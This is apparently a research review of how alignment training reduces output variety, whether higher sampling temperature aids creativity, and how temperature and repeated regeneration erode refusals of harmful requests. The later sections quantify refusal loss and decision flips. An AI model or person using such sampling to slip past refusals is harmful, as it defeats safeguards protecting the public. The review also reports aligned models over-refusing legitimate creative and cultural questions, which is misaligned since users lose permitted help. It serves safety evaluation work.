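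The similarity scores probably overstate the problem somewhat. Random pairs of responses scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but those pairs answered different requests. Fifty people asked to describe the same iPhone case would also write fairly similar sentences, so a comparison with human answers would show how much of the 0.8 score comes from the subject. The main results also don't compare the models with their base versions, so they show that the responses are similar but not that alignment made them so.

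### Where in training the variety disappears

The developers of Olmo 3 published the model at every stage of its training, which allowed Karouzos and colleagues to trace the loss of variety. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, sampling 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

The versions belong to three lines, Think, Instruct and RL-Zero, which start from the same base model. Think learns to reason step by step before answering. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Instruct starts from Think's supervised version and trains on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both continue with preference training and then reinforcement learning, which mostly rewards answers that a program can check. RL-Zero skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.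 The table shows the change in semantic distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training but lost their variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, particularly Think's reliance on two teachers. Instruct's supervised stage recovered a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost, so fine-tuning on broader data can restore some of it. But the two lines ended up almost equally narrow. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety, but its versions solved only 50–61% of school maths problems, against 93% for Think, and their stories were no better than the base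 model's.

Other studies disagree about which training stage reduces variety most. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the series, on story writing. In the 7-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning cut it by 42.3% and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of preference training, cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, cutting it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

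Liu attributes the loss of variety to DPO. He sampled ten answers to each question and measured the share of questions on which all ten amounted to the same answer. In one series of models, that share rose from 0% for the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. This measure detects only total collapse, so a fall from ten different answers to two wouldn't register. The share also varied between finished models, from 28.5% for a Qwen model to 1.0% for a Mistral model. Tulu 3, which also went through DPO, ended at 0.5%. DPO by itself therefore doesn't explain much, and Karouzos and colleagues' emphasis on the data fits these mixed results better.

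### Why raters reward the familiar

Human raters are one reason preference training makes models less varied. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and that they judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters therefore favour conventional answers over unusual ones of equal quality, and calls this typicality bias.

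They tested it on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which each response has one rating for correctness and another for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and used two large base models to calculate how predictable each response was. More predictable responses tended to have higher helpfulness ratings. The strength of the effect, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the other, where zero would mean no bias.

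Raters clearly favour the more predictable of two equally correct answers, but "bias" may be too strong a word for all of this preference. The more predictable answer may also be better organised or easier to follow, and a rater who prefers it for that reason is responding to a real difference in quality.

To see how a slight preference can have a large effect, suppose that the reward for an answer is its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Preference training looks for the model that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty's weight is β. Among answers of equal quality, the best solution is

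p_aligned ∝ p_base^γ, with γ = 1 + α / β

Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution in the same way as a temperature below 1.

Suppose a base model is asked for a metaphor about time and has three equally good answers, a river, a thief and a rubber band, and α is 0.5. In the standard model of how raters choose, the probability of preferring one answer to another is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in reward. Raters would then mildly prefer the river, choosing it over the thief 56% of the time and over the rubber band 61% of the time. The table shows the result of training on these preferences with a strong penalty and a weak one.

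| Time is a ... | Base model | β = 0.5 (γ = 2) | β = 0.1 (γ = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 50% | 65.8% | 95.2% |
| thief | 30% | 23.7% | 4.4% |
| rubber band | 20% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Effective options | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

With the weak penalty, the river makes up 95% of the answers, although raters only narrowly preferred it. Training pushes the model toward the most rewarding answer rather than matching the raters' 56-to-44 split, and only the penalty keeps the other answers from disappearing. These numbers are invented, and the α that Zhang and colleagues measured can't replace the 0.5, because they used the average per token rather than the probability of a whole answer.

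Using a single scoring model reduces variety further. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each response or pair of responses, and the raters often disagreed about which of two good answers was better. Scoring models matched human ratings less well in those cases. Training a model to maximize one such score does nothing to preserve an answer that ten of the 25 people would have chosen.

But typicality bias can't be the whole explanation, because in several of these models supervised fine-tuning removed the most variety, and nobody compares answers during that stage.

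### Whether base models already contain the sameness

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that a model learns to favour certain answers when it is first trained to predict text, and that alignment training only reveals this tendency. West is the same Peter West who found base models to be more creative.

Researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples plus 30 that showed how to write a metaphor. None of the 30 used the five test topics or the images the researchers expected to see. The model still came to favour a particular image for four of the five topics.

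Next they added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image the model already produced most often, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When the metaphor used a food image, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it and mostly kept using its usual image. It adopted the sandwich image only when the same example appeared five to seven times.

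They also produced the effect without further training. Base models gave varied answers when completing "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of that text, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. Answers on other topics were less uniform, and Llama's most common image for hope appeared in only 33% of its answers.

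Yang and colleagues got a similar result with a different method. They had a large base model write answers, and a small aligned model supplied the next word whenever the large model's confidence in it was low. The branching factor fell quickly, and most of the small model's words came near the start of the answers.

Metaphors on five topics are a narrow test. Recent base models may also have been trained on a lot of chatbot text, so a cheerful opening would prompt them to imitate it. Fortier and colleagues suspect something like this for Qwen3. But both experiments suggest that a base model can write in many ways, and that alignment training makes one of them the default, the one that resembles a helpful assistant with conventional taste. The model retains the other ways to some extent, which is why some prompting methods can recover part of the lost variety.

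### Whether safety training is to blame

Researchers widely attribute the lack of variety in model outputs to safety training, according to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026). *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), for example, argues that making models less biased and toxic also makes them less creative, citing the finding that aligned versions of Llama 2 wrote less varied customer profiles and product reviews than the base versions. But the aligned versions had also been trained to follow instructions and give responses that raters preferred, so the comparison can't show which part of the training reduced variety.

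A proper test would train two models identically, except that one never sees any safety data, and then compare the variety of their responses to harmless requests. No one seems to have published such a test. Rios-Sialer writes that how to make AI safe without making it homogenising "remains understudied".

*RLCD* (2023) comes closest to testing whether alignment training makes models less varied, though only in a short passage. The paper introduced a training method and applied it separately to harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines. The resulting models were about as varied as those trained by other methods, except that the smaller harmlessness model scored lower because its refusals were repetitive. The score used at most 20 words of each response, so a set of refusals with the same opening would lower it considerably. The lower score therefore reflects repeated wording in refusals,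 which few customers will mind, and doesn't show whether the model's poems became less varied.

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) did isolate safety data, but it measured harm and general performance rather than variety. Mixing 500 to 1,000 safety examples with 20,000 ordinary ones, in line with the 5% figure above, made the models substantially less harmful without reducing their performance. If so little data is enough, safety training need not account for much of what a model learns about writing. This is only suggestive, since the same small set of examples transformed the models' answers to dangerous requests.

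The better argument is that the sameness appears even without safety training. A base model with no refusal training settles on the river after one cheerful sentence. HelpSteer's raters favoured predictable text when judging helpfulness, not harm. Karouzos and colleagues saw the steepest loss of variety in a model that was learning to reason from two teachers, although they didn't separate out any safety examples in its data. Safety training is probably a minor cause of stale prose, but nobody can say how minor without the direct test.

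Safety training restricts what models will write about. *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that writers who tried to use a model for dark or complex themes complained that it refused some requests. One writer said every story ended with a moralising conclusion. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found that aligned models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions about the cultures of 16 countries, compared with 12.4% of harmless ones. In two model families, the gap widened with each stage of alignment training.

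Customers may describe both problems as a lack of variety, but the problems need different remedies. Looser safeguards would help a crime writer whose model won't describe a murder. They probably wouldn't help a writer whose model compares time to a river in every chapter, and they would still add risk.

### When narrower output is better

Some of the variety that alignment training removes consists of mistakes. The base version of Olmo 3 solved school maths problems on 56% of attempts and the Think version on 93%, so the base model's answers varied partly because many were wrong. Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of mistakes from real narrowing by measuring variety among correct answers only. Real narrowing accounted for 83% of the lost variety on a test of following precise instructions, 57–64% in maths, and less than 10% on one of the coding tests.

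Stories have no correct answer, but they can be incoherent, and nobody wants the variety that incoherence adds. Karouzos and colleagues report that, in a study by Shypula and colleagues, models with preference training were more varied than others when only high-quality responses were counted. The 63% loss of variety in Olmo's stories therefore probably overstates how much useful variety a novelist would lose.

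However, when a model's answers vary little, its accuracy depends on whether its usual answer is right. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues took each model's most common answer out of 16 for each question. For every model, this was less accurate than using its single greedy answer, because the models kept converging on the misconception.

The case for narrow output is strongest for refusals. Suppose a model refuses a request for help with a weapon 98% of the time. If the attempts are independent, a user who presses "regenerate" 20 times has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one answer. Variety is a defect here, and *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* treats uniform output as a goal of safety work and varied output as a goal of creative work.

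Safety and creative variety are goals for different prompts, so a model could in principle respond predictably to questions about weapons and still vary its ghost stories. A temperature setting applies to both kinds of prompt alike.

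## Does a higher temperature produce more creative text?

A higher temperature makes stories slightly more novel and slightly harder to follow. It helps more with tasks that call for many short answers, where software can filter out the bad ones. Stories gain little partly because much of the probability that a higher temperature moves away from the most likely words goes to bad ones. Newer truncation methods remove most of those bad words, which keeps text readable at temperatures of 1.5 or even 2, but there is little good evidence that the text is better or more varied than at 1.

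### Single words and whole ideas

People who call a text creative may be referring to variety, novelty or quality. Variety is how much the texts in a set differ from one another. A single text can be novel if it differs from what readers have seen before. Quality is everything that makes a text worth reading, including coherence, or whether a reader can follow it. Text can have some of these properties without the others. For example, pages of random letters are varied and novel but worthless, and an app that sent every customer the same unfamiliar story would offer novelty without variety.

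Temperature acts on one token at a time, while an idea for a story usually depends on many tokens that fit together. If a ghost turns out to be the narrator's future self, the clues, the dialogue and the ending all have to agree. A higher temperature makes the model choose less likely tokens more often, but it doesn't coordinate these choices. It can replace "river" with "stream" without changing the metaphor. Occasionally an odd word near the start redirects the whole story, because the model continues from what it has already written. This is probably the main way that a higher temperature leads to new ideas.

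The same temperature also applies to the parts of a story that should be predictable. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a roleplayer wants many options when the model invents a character's name, but accuracy when it uses the name again later.

### What readers notice

In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2, with a top-k of 50. They compared 100 stories per temperature with a baseline story produced by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The wording differed from the baseline at temperatures well below 1, and temperatures above 1 didn't increase the difference much. The meaning moved slightly further from the baseline as the temperature rose, but the stories at different temperatures overlapped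 heavily. In a small sample, higher temperatures produced unusual stories sooner.

They then asked 36 people to rate five stories each, from a pool of 31, on five-point scales. For each increase of 1 in temperature, novelty rose by 0.31 points and difficulty in following the story rose by 0.24. Going from greedy decoding to T = 2 would therefore raise novelty by about 0.6 points and lower coherence by about half a point. Temperature had no clear effect on whether the text read like a typical story or whether its sentences connected properly.

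Even this small gain may overstate what a deployer would get. The raters judged novelty against the greedy story, and at the lowest temperature the model could produce only one other story. Some of the gain may therefore come from moving away from near-greedy decoding, which a writing app at T = 1 has already done. The study was also small, with one prompt and one model from 2023. Its raters agreed only moderately, and the effect on coherence barely reached statistical significance.

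Later studies using other measures also give little support to the idea that raising the temperature makes text more creative. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic difference in style between T = 0 and T = 1. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no discernible correlation between temperature and "convergent creativity", roughly how well an answer does its job. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026), models had to produce words that were original but still suited a cue. The trade-off between originality and suitability was harsher at high temperature, where GPT-4's answers to 68 of the 539 cues were invalid.

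Raising the temperature is more useful in chemistry. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) used Llama 3 8B to propose molecules at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. The molecules became steadily more diverse as the temperature rose, while the share that were valid and met the requirements fell noticeably only at 1.25 and 1.5. Software can check whether a molecule is valid, so a chemist can discard the failures and keep the extra variety, whereas a novelist would have to read every failed story to find the good one.

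### Why the extra probability goes to the wrong words

Banayeeanzade and colleagues trace the problem to the model's probabilities for each next token. They call a token valid if it can lead to an acceptable answer, and ask how much of the probability goes to valid tokens and how evenly the model spreads that share among them.

Suppose a model gives one good word a 90% probability of coming next, gives nine other good words 1% each, and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 10,000 bad words. The table shows how temperature changes these invented probabilities without truncation.

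| Temperature | Favourite word | Nine other good words | 10,000 bad words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.2 | 75.7% | 16.0% | 8.3% |
| 1.5 | 39.7% | 17.8% | 42.6% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 84.4% |

The nine good alternatives never get more than about 18% of the probability between them, and most of it ends up on the bad words, the "unreliable tail" of the distribution. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this a failure of shape calibration. A model with perfect shape calibration would give each token a probability proportional to the number of valid answers it leads to, which here might mean about 10% for each good word.

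Researchers tested the effect of temperature on tasks where they could list every valid answer. When Olmo 3 7B had to produce two to four random digits, every sequence of the right length was valid and should have been equally likely. The model instead made a few sequences far more probable than the rest. Raising the temperature spread the probability more widely, but an increasing share went to invalid output. This trade-off got worse as the sequences got longer.

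Truncation can remove the bad tokens if they all rank below the good ones. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random US state. When the researchers kept only as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid ones, the model produced every state and no invalid answers. The model had ranked the tokens correctly, and the usual truncation rules failed only because they set the cutoff in the wrong place.

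Stories are harder, because good and bad words are mixed together in the ranking. This is a failure of order calibration, the second problem in the study. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B wrote very short stories beginning with "In". The researchers forced it to use a different candidate token next each time, let it finish each story greedily, and had a judge model score the results out of 10. The top-ranked token, "2045", led to a story that scored 10. "Darth", ranked about 35,000th, led to a story set in Darth Vader's castle that also scored 10. But the token ranked 508th, a Chinese word in the middle of an English sentence, led to a score of 5. A top-k of 50 would exclude "Darth", and any cut-off loose enough to include it would also include the Chinese word and many other bad tokens.

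These losses compound over a text. If a cut-off removes 10% of the good continuations at each of 20 choices, only 12% of the good texts remain possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also proved a limit for an idealised model in which all valid tokens rank first and probability shrinks by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If almost every answer has to be valid and only temperature is adjusted, coverage of the valid answers falls by roughly half or more at each point where the text could branch, which leaves about a thousandth or less after ten such points.

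In an experiment to estimate how much variety the cut-offs lose in practice, models chose only among tokens labelled valid for the first two steps, then continued normally. The average semantic distance between responses was 0.40. With ordinary methods, it was at most 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for both top-p and temperature without truncation, even at the best temperature and cut-off settings found that kept at least 80% of the output valid. These figures varied by 0.11 to 0.15 either way, so the order of the methods is uncertain. Larger models were only modestly better at ranking good words above bad ones.

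The story results depend on a judge that agreed with human labels about 81% of the time, and its errors would make good and bad words look somewhat mixed even if the model had ranked them perfectly. The judge also scored grammar, sense and overall quality rather than originality. But the digit and state tests needed no judge, and they show the same basic problem with temperature. I expect the problem to exist in fiction too, though it may be less severe than the measurements suggest.

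### How min-p made high temperatures readable

In the invented example, min-p with a fraction of 0.05 removes all 10,000 bad words at T = 2, leaving the favourite with 51% of the probability and the nine other good words with 49% between them. A top-p of 0.9 would keep thousands of the bad words. At T = 1, however, the same min-p setting also removes the nine good alternatives, because each has only a ninetieth of the favourite's probability. Min-p users may therefore have to raise the temperature to get any variety.

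Nguyen and colleagues used GSM8K, a school maths test, to show how temperature affects coherence, since a model that drifts into nonsense can't finish a calculation. At T = 1, Llama 3.1 8B solved about 80% of the problems with either top-p or min-p. At T = 2, it solved 0.08% with a top-p of 0.9 and 32% with a min-p of 0.05, still far below the 85% it solved with greedy decoding.

Nguyen and colleagues also claimed that min-p produced better creative writing. GPT-4 Turbo compared stories from a small open model with stories the same model had written at T = 1 without truncation. With a min-p of 0.1 at T = 1.5, the model won 56.5% of the comparisons. The full results also include a run with the same settings and a different random seed, in which it won 52.9%. Each figure has a margin of error of 3.7 points, so the advantage could be very small. A separate test by Ilya Gusev, which they cite,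 was more favourable. Those settings scored 62, against 51.5 for the baseline at T = 1.

In one study, 54 people rated stories by Llama 3 70B at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. The study reported that min-p consistently beat top-p in both quality and diversity.

### The dispute over min-p

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the data and rejected that conclusion. They found that the original paper had left out the ratings for sampling with no truncation, which were a third of the total. At the high-diversity settings, min-p was significantly better in five of 12 comparisons, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. The original analysis had pooled all the settings, including a top-p of 0.1, which is so strict that it made top-p look bad. More participants said in their written comments that they preferred the untruncated stories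 than said they preferred min-p's.

Schaeffer and colleagues also ran GSM8K on 18 models at 31 temperatures, giving each truncation method the same number of attempts to find its best settings. Min-p did no better overall than the other methods. Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reports that the method made little difference for 15 of the models and that top-p did better for the other three. After a correction to the prompt format, min-p did better for two models. Nguyen and colleagues also withdrew a claim that over 54,000 software projects used min-p after the critics challenged it, explaining that their search had produced many false positives.

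Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study in response to criticism of their ratings. They explained that their original software had applied temperature after truncation, which hid much of the difference between the methods. This time they applied temperature first, used a less extreme top-p, and showed participants one full story per setting instead of three short extracts. The table gives the average quality ratings out of 10.

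| Truncation | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 6.67 | 7.37 | 1.23 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 7.20 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 7.57 | 7.50 | 5.80 |
| Min-p 0.05 | 7.33 | 6.03 | 1.27 |

Min-p kept stories readable at temperatures where other methods failed. But neither min-p setting scored higher at T = 2 than at T = 1, and Nguyen and colleagues concede that quality at high temperatures may be lower than at the best low temperatures. The critics argue more forcefully that min-p outperforms other methods mainly in conditions that nobody seeking the best text would choose.

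For a min-p of 0.05, the paper reports that the diversity rating rose from 6.63 at T = 1 to 7.80 at T = 2, which would be a benefit of the higher temperature. Schaeffer and colleagues say the public data give 5.80 at T = 2, which would mean the rating fell. With a min-p of 0.1, the rating hardly changed, from 6.97 to 7.10. Whichever figure is right, participants who read one story per setting couldn't judge how much the stories at that setting differed from one another, and that is the variety a customer notices after pressing "regenerate".

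I think the critics are right that min-p hasn't been shown to produce better or more varied stories than ordinary settings. It does make high temperatures much more usable, as Nguyen and colleagues say, and the critics accept that the data weakly suggest a benefit there.

In tests, two newer methods further reduced the damage that high temperatures do to stories. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) limits the entropy of the words it keeps. In a writing test with Llama 3.1 8B, its win rate fell by 3.78% between T = 1 and T = 2, while top-p's fell by 34.06%. *p-less Sampling* (2025) needs no threshold from the user. On 100 story prompts, its results stayed fairly stable above T = 1, while those of other methods, including min-p, generally got worse. Both tests judged stories one at a time, so they don't show whether high temperatures add variety.

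### What a deployer gains by raising the temperature

For fiction and roleplay, the evidence suggests that a deployer gains little by going much above T = 1. Readers notice only a small increase in novelty, and the loss of coherence hurts long stories most. Good truncation prevents much of the incoherence that a high temperature causes, but no study here convincingly shows that combining the two produces more varied stories.

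The incentive is stronger where a company generates many short answers and can check them automatically, as with molecules. Brainstorming product names may be similar, since a person can quickly skip a bad name. The evidence on synthetic data is mixed. Temperature barely affected how useful Zhu and colleagues' training data was, but Nguyen and colleagues describe a project that used T = 1.5 with a min-p of 0.3 to generate practice data for AI agents. The project's team found that these settings made the data more diverse while preserving accuracy.

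Many guides still describe temperature as a creativity control, and deployers who believe them will try a higher value because it is easy to do. Before min-p, they would quickly have lowered it again because the output was gibberish. With better truncation the text stays readable, so a deployer may leave the temperature at 1.5 or 2 even if the stories are no more original. Howard and colleagues argue that by making high temperatures more practical, these methods have widened the gap between usable settings and safe ones. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged in their own paper that high temperatures might help people get around safety training, although they knew of no case where this had happened.

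## How much does a higher temperature weaken refusals?

A higher temperature makes refusals less reliable, but the effect on any one answer is fairly small. In tests of seven open-weight models, the models still gave about 97% of the refusals they gave under greedy decoding when sampled at T = 1, and 92% at T = 2. The risk is greater when a user can make the same request many times, even at T = 1. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 mainly makes a model's answers less consistent and has little effect on the average amount of harmful output.

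### How a flatter distribution can miss a refusal

Safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens of a response, a finding that Howard and colleagues credit to Qi and colleagues (2025). Refusal openings are very uniform. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 7B refused 91 of the 100 harmful requests in one test set, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". After those words, a refusal is the natural continuation. If the software samples the start of a helpful answer instead, the model continues from there and may give the answer.

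As an invented example, suppose a model has only two possible openings, one that always leads to a refusal and one that always leads to an answer. If the refusal has a 98% probability at T = 1, the odds of a refusal are 49 to 1. At T = 2, the formula takes the square root of the odds, which gives 7 to 1, so the probability of a refusal falls to 87.5%. The last column of the table gives 1 − r¹⁰, the chance that at least one of ten independent responses is not a refusal, where r is the probability of refusing.

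| Temperature | Odds of a refusal | Probability of a refusal | At least one non-refusal in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 260 to 1 | 99.6% | 4% |
| 1 | 49 to 1 | 98.0% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 13 to 1 | 93.1% | 51% |
| 2 | 7 to 1 | 87.5% | 74% |

A higher temperature pushes any two-way choice towards 50–50, so it makes refusals less likely for requests that a model usually refuses and more likely for those it usually answers. For example, a model that refused a borderline request 30% of the time at T = 1 would refuse it about 40% of the time at T = 2.

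Truncation can make the refusal rate drop suddenly instead of gradually. With a top-p of 0.9, the software discards the helpful opening as long as the refusal has at least 90% of the probability, so this model would refuse every time at T = 1 and T = 1.5. At T = 2 the refusal has only 87.5%, so the software keeps the helpful opening and the model answers one time in eight. A min-p fraction of 0.1 gives the same result. With a top-p of 0.8, the model would refuse every time at all four temperatures.

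### Why real models do better than the example

A real model can refuse in many ways, so a response without the usual refusal opening rarely complies. Howard and colleagues took the 1,019 harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 had refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each at three temperatures. The table shows the share of samples in each group.

| Response | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
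|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a standard opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
| Coherent non-refusal | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Gibberish or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

The share of samples with a standard refusal opening fell by 25 percentage points between T = 1 and T = 2, but the share of coherent non-refusals rose by about two points. Most of the samples without a standard opening were still refusals, such as explanations that the requested act is illegal.

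One likely reason is that the model processes the whole prompt again for every token, so the request still influences the response after an odd first word. The tendency to refuse also exists before the response begins. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the end of the prompt to predict whether greedy decoding would lead to a refusal. For all seven models, the classifier scored a prompt that the model refused higher than one that it didn't more than 99% of the time.

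An unusual opening may still weaken that tendency. The researchers tracked a pattern of internal activity in Qwen2.5 that is associated with refusing. When a sample at T = 2 repeated the first four tokens of the greedy refusal, the pattern was active at 56% of those positions, compared with 26% when the sample used a different refusal phrase. But the pattern seems to respond partly to the wording of refusals, so the different wording may explain some of the drop.

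The example also assumes that every prompt is equally likely to fail, but real failures are concentrated in certain prompts. Qwen2.5 gave a coherent non-refusal in 6.2% of its samples at T = 2. If each prompt had that chance, 47% of prompts would have produced at least one non-refusal in ten samples. The actual figure was 25%, for a group that also included 88 harmless prompts. Most prompts never failed, and those that did failed in roughly a quarter of their samples.

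### Refusals lost between T = 1 and T = 2

Howard and colleagues measured this as a baseline for refusal-gated decoding, their method for preserving greedy-decoding refusals at high temperatures. They ran seven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts, 1,300 that a model should refuse and 1,350 that it should answer. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they drew ten samples per temperature, and three judge models voted on whether each sample was a refusal.

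The table shows the average share of prompts refused under greedy decoding that were also refused in a single sample, with the three prompt sets weighted equally. It also shows the share of these prompts for which at least one of the ten samples was a coherent non-refusal.

| Model | Preserved, T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | Any of ten, T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.1% | 92.8% | 91.5% | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
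| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.4% | 94.7% | 93.3% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 95.9% | 94.4% | 86.7% | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 97.6% | 96.3% | 94.6% | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 95.2% | 92.0% | 88.3% | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 97.9% | 92.2% | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Average | 96.8% | 95.1% | 91.9% | 11.4% | 16.1% | 23.2% |

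If a service received 1,000 requests that greedy decoding would refuse, the average model would lose 32 of those refusals at T = 1, 49 at T = 1.5 and 81 at T = 2. Most advice to creative developers stays between 0.9 and 1.1, where the loss is small. The hobbyist's preset of 1.3 would lose about 4% of refusals, judging by the figures for T = 1 and T = 1.5. Some programs allow T = 2, where the loss rises to about 8%, but few guides recommend it.

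Two models lost refusals slowly up to T = 1.5 and faster after that. Llama lost 2.1% of its refusals at T = 1.5 and 7.8% at T = 2, and Qwen3.8 lost 5.6% and 13.3%. Truncation may explain the faster loss, since a cut-off can exclude the tokens that begin a helpful answer until a higher temperature makes them probable enough to pass it. The models also used different truncation rules. Llama ran with p-less sampling, and the others kept their providers' recommended settings, from a top-p of 0.8 for two of the Qwen models to 0.95 for the Gemma models. These results are therefore a poor basis for ranking the models, and a deployer who loosens the truncation may see different ones.

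Not every lost refusal is a safety failure, and the preservation figures include two kinds that aren't:

- **Some of the refused prompts were harmless.** Depending on the model, 8% to 17% of the greedy refusals were of prompts that the test sets label as safe to answer.
- **Some of the responses were gibberish.** Howard and colleagues counted these as lost refusals in the preservation figures. For Qwen3.8, gibberish made up as much as 7% of the samples in one set of results at T = 2, so part of its sudden drop is nonsense and not compliance. The any-of-ten figures leave gibberish out.

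The researchers didn't report how many of the lost refusals turned into harmful answers, but they give limited evidence from 31 prompts to which the models had first seemed to agree and then declined. At T = 2, 104 of the 310 samples for these prompts were coherent non-refusals, and the judges labelled 31 of the 310 harmful. These prompts are unusual, so the ratio may be different for ordinary refusals.

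For prompts that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7% to 1.4% of samples at T = 2 were harmful, depending on the model. That is reassuring for a writing app, because nearly all of its requests should be of this kind. But without the same figure for T = 1, it's unclear how much of this small rate is due to the higher temperature.

Preservation also counts only the greedy refusals that sampling loses, not the refusals that sampling adds. Over the 1,300 prompts that a model should refuse, greedy decoding refused 83.2% on average and sampling at T = 2 refused 79.7%, a net loss of 3.5 percentage points. The loss ranged from about 1 point for the largest Gemma model to nearly 9 for Qwen3.8. New refusals offset a good part of the lost ones, as the two-way example would predict for borderline requests.

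Even with greedy decoding, about one in six of the harmful prompts did not get a refusal, which is several times the net loss of refusals from the higher temperature. The temperature setting matters less here than which requests a model has learned to refuse.

### Unstable answers at T = 1 and below

Most products run at or below T = 1, and two studies focus on that range. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Each model answered each prompt five times per temperature, without truncation, and a judge model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as refusing, partly complying or complying. The table gives the share of prompts with a decision flip, meaning that the five responses didn't all get the same label.

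| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Flips became more common in every model as the temperature rose, although much of the increase had already happened by T = 0.3. A developer who lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.7 for safety gains less stability than a proportional effect would give. Gemma's flip rate falls by only 1.3 points, and Qwen 3's doesn't fall at all.

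Yet the share of responses that fully complied was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that high-temperature responses may have been too incoherent to engage with the request, which is possible because the decoding settings did not remove unlikely tokens. Sampling may also have turned some complete answers into partial ones or refusals, just as it turned some refusals into answers. The full-compliance figure also excludes partial answers, which can contain dangerous details.

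A higher temperature can make a model flip between refusing and complying with the same request much more often without changing its average compliance rate. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, it always refuses 90 and always complies with the other 10. At T = 1, it always refuses 80 and complies half the time with the other 20. The average compliance rate is 10% in both cases. But if a researcher makes each request five times, about 19 of the 100 get both refusals and compliant answers at T = 1, compared with none under greedy decoding.

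Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found the same pattern in a larger experiment. They tested nine models at six temperatures from 0 to 1 and collected about 322,000 responses, which six judge models assessed. The flip rate reached 53.0% at T = 1 among the more vulnerable models, even where the average success rate of harmful requests changed only modestly. Because 53.0% is a peak, it should be compared with Larsen's highest figure, 23.6%, rather than the average of 19.4%.

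Prasad and Pal also compressed the models by storing their parameters with less precision, as hobbyists often do to fit a model on a home computer. In seven of the nine models, harmful requests succeeded no more often at the strongest compression than without compression. In the weakest model, SmolLM3 3B, the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Compression and a higher temperature didn't systematically worsen each other's effects.

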